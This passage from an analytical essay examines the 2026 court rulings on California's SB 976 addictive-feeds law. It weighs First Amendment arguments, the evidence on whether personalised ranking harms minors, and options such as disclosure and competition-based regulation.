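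Meta, Google and TikTok then brought their own cases, which included details of how their feeds work. On 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused to block the rules on personalised feeds. Each company had argued that its feed conveys a message, roughly "we think you will find this interesting". Davila answered that the companies had made no such judgement, because they relied on models that predict what will keep someone engaged. He described the resulting feed as "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". In his example, reported in Stanciuc (2026), *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, a platform promotes cat videos because an algorithm predicts that the user will watch them, not because its directors think cats are good.

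This was a preliminary ruling on whether the companies were likely to win. On 21 August, Davila also refused to suspend the rules during their appeal, finding that they had not shown compliance would cause them irreparable harm (MLex, *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law*, 2026). The appeal was still before the Ninth Circuit in early November (Rijo, *TikTok faces one-hour default teen feed limit in California after court loss*, 2026).

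New York, which passed a similar law in 2024, joined 23 other states, including Texas and Utah, in a brief in the earlier appeal. California went further in September 2026 by enacting AB 1709, which prohibits addictive feeds and other addictive features for minors. The same three companies have also sued over that law, according to EPIC's *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge*.

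### Is a feed a mirror?

A ranked feed does more than mirror its users. X's staff decided that copying a link should count for many times as much as a like, and Twitter's ranking showed people political posts that they said they didn't want. The mirror comparison also fits badly with California's case for requiring a parent's permission, since there would be little reason to require it for a feed that only reflected its users.

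But the ruling can stand without the comparison. The companies pointed out that their employees chose to maximise engagement. Davila accepted that people make such decisions, but not that the decisions express anything. A supermarket manager who puts the milk at the back so that customers walk past everything else makes a deliberate choice without making a statement. A penalty for low-quality news is closer to an editor's judgement, but SB 976 lets companies keep such penalties as long as they apply them to all minors alike.

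Minors have free-speech rights of their own, including a right to receive information. Mackey (2026) argues in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*, a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, that the law violates these rights. Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights*, similarly complains that the ruling makes it harder for minors to find lawful content efficiently. California can reply that teenagers may still search for any subject and follow any creator, but this helps only those who know what to look for. Ellie House first questioned her sexuality because of recommendations she hadn't asked for. A Californian teenager who might learn something similar from TikTok would need consent for such a feed from a parent, whom she may not want to ask.

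### Regulating speech under another name

Critics of both the lawsuits and the statutes can argue more broadly that the harm must come from the videos, because nobody would get hooked on an endless feed of blank screens. If so, a company can reduce the harm only by showing people different videos, and a court that punishes the "design" is really punishing speech.

The second step of the argument doesn't hold for every feature. A company can stop sending notifications at midnight, or pause autoplay after an hour, without changing which videos it offers. People also watch more of almost anything when the next item starts automatically. The argument is much stronger against claims about ranking, because any change to the ranking changes what people see. It is strongest when the complaint is about a particular video, as in Nylah Anderson's case.

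California argues that SB 976's restriction depends only on whether a company used personal information to choose the videos a minor sees, whatever those videos contain. The district court accepted that the definition of an addictive feed doesn't single out any content. This helps California's defence, but the law could still be struck down. If the Ninth Circuit decides that the feeds are expressive after all, California will have to justify the restriction, and the scientific evidence will matter much more than it has so far.

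That evidence is mixed. In MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026), the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argues that personalised feeds are "habit-forming, addictive, and cause an array of harms to children". *Digital Addiction* supports the claim that whole apps are habit-forming for adults, but it found no clear effect on depression or anxiety. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Early Win Defending Law Protecting Children* cites associations as evidence of harm, such as more severe symptoms of depression among young people who spend more time online, but unhappy teenagers may simply go online more. None of this evidence separates the effects of personalised ranking from those of the rest of the app, and the law depends on that distinction.

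In 2011 the Supreme Court rejected similar evidence when it struck down a Californian law against selling violent video games to children, partly because the studies linked the games to aggression without showing that they caused it. California could reply that it should need less proof for SB 976, because the law bans no videos and lets parents overrule it. The success of that argument would depend on how strict a test the court applied. A randomised trial that gave some teenagers a non-personalised feed for several months would test causation better than another survey, and platforms could run one easily.

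### Adults and public debate

Nearly all of these duties protect minors, and they address harm to health. An adult whose feed has made him enjoy political anger would have almost no claim. SB 976 doesn't cover him, and American courts don't treat a change in someone's opinions as an injury he can sue over. A duty of loyalty like the one Balkin proposes might help him, but Congress hasn't enacted one.

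*Moody* is a more basic obstacle to laws meant to improve public debate. A state that required platforms to use bridging-based ranking because feeds had become too partisan would be trying to correct the mix of opinions, which is the aim the majority rejected. The same objection would apply to a law that made platforms show more news or less outrage. The First Amendment would protect a company's own choice to do any of these things.

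Disclosure rules have a better chance of surviving a free-speech challenge. One of the laws in *Moody* required platforms to explain each decision to remove or alter a post, and an appeals court thought that explaining millions of decisions a day would be too burdensome. Publishing one set of ranking weights, or the result of one year-long holdout experiment, would take far less work. But even a short disclosure can fail, as when Davila blocked the part of SB 976 that required companies to publish how many minors use their services.

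A state could also pass a law to promote competition rather than to change which opinions people see. In *Moody*, the majority distinguished the Texas law from earlier rules that made cable companies carry local television stations. The Court had upheld those rules because their purpose was to keep the stations in business, not to change the balance of views. A law that made platforms open their feeds to independent ranking software might survive for the same reason. It would affect public debate only if many people switched to that software, and few people change even the settings they already have.
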